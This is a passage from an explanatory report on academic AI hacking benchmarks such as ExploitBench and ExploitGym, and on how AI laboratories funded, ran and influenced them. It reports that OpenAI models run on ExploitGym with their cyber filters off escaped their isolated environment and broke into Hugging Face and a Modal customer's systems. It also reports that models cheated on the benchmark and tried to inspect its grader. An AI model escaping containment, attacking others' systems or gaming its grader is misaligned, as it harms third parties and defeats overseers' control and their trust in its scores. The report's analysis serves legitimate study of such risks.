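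ExploitBench and ExploitGym both cite CVE-Bench, but neither cites the 2024 one-day paper. The Illinois group's visible influence on academic work in 2026 comes from its benchmark, not from the 87% result. Wang and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities as related work, so academics were by then drawing on laboratories' evaluations too.

### Who proposes, runs and pays for the tests

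ExploitGym had two starting points, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). At the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, Nico Schiller's adviser came up with the idea in early February 2026, after discussions with researchers from Google. Schiller was already building a prototype when a researcher who had worked on CyberGym gave a talk at the institute. The Max Planck and Berkeley groups discovered that they were planning similar tests and decided to work together.

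Google's researchers therefore had some influence on one of the founding groups, though it is unclear whether they suggested the test or only discussed the subject. The Berkeley group could have had the same idea from its own work, since it had left exploitation out of CyberGym. The paper credits the academics with the design and method, and the companies with commenting on the design, helping to arrange access to their models and assisting with some experiments. Seven of its authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whereas the three benchmark papers from 2025 listed no employees of AI laboratories.

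The academics had practical reasons to cooperate. Mythos Preview was not public, so nobody could test it without Anthropic's agreement. The tests were also expensive. The 123 main runs of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench would have cost about $25,000, at an average of $204 each, and running GPT-5.5 once on all of ExploitGym cost about $31,000. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley free credits to use its models.

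Accounts differ on who ran the Claude models on ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted every experiment and that Anthropic had "no involvement in the measurements themselves." Anthropic's account, by Cheng and colleagues, says that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the ExploitBench team, who verified them. A footnote in the ExploitBench paper fits Anthropic's account better, because it says the four Claude models had five runs per flaw and the other models had three. Who ran the models matters less because the grading was automatic. But the published transcripts cover only the publicly available models, so outsiders cannot check the Mythos Preview runs, which produced the main result.

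Anthropic has since publicly called for more benchmarks like these and offered support, including funding, to outside researchers who build them. It also worked with MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, to develop its own exploit test, SCONE-bench, in which agents steal simulated funds from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. In 2023, by contrast, InterCode-CTF had taken its puzzles from an existing contest without any visible request from a laboratory.

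Anthropic published its ExploitGym scores within two weeks of the paper's release. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.ai were also using the benchmark by July.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

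OpenAI had been running ExploitGym internally on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports that security staff at both companies noticed and stopped the activity.

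In its July statement, OpenAI said the models had been looking for solutions to ExploitGym, based on its own early reading of the evidence. If that is right, many of those solutions may not have existed, because ExploitGym was built without a finished exploit for every task.

Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley authors, told Bloomberg that models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but only inside the test environment. His team had expected them to look for shortcuts, so it restricted their network access and used the AI judge to deny credit for solutions that avoided the intended flaw. Because the judge corrects scores after a run, it cannot contain an agent during one. The earlier attempts to inspect ExploitBench's grader were a milder sign of the same problem.

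CyberGym was also linked to the incident. Modal, a cloud company, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a customer's test environment, and Axios reported that the account held material related to CyberGym. One source said the environment was open to anyone on the internet but did not know who had set it up. Anyone can copy a public benchmark, and its developers cannot control how securely other people run it.

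OpenAI acknowledged that its practice of disabling the filters had been inadequate, and it tightened its controls on later training and testing. He called for stricter tests, more secure evaluation software, and formal guarantees from developers that their models cannot attack other people's software. Such guarantees are a far more demanding standard than a low benchmark score.

The breach is better evidence of academic influence than a citation. It shows that OpenAI was running an academic benchmark on an unreleased model about two months after the ExploitGym paper came out, and was willing to spend heavily on the test. But OpenAI did not necessarily depend on academics to test for exploitation. It already had its own CTF tasks and test networks, and two of its employees had co-written the paper. It could have built a similar test itself, probably more slowly. The benchmark was not to blame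 for the breach, since OpenAI chose the test environment and removed the filters.

The incident also provided evidence about hacking ability that the benchmarks could not. The models attacked a working company with its own security staff, without being given a description of a flaw there. The defenders caught the attack, and one incident does not show how often such attacks would succeed.

ARC and AutoAttacker had already discussed the risk of an AI system getting out of human control. After July 2026, anyone testing a strong model's hacking ability had to treat the test as a possible source of harm. This may make academics more dependent on laboratories, because few universities have both access to the strongest models and the means to contain them.
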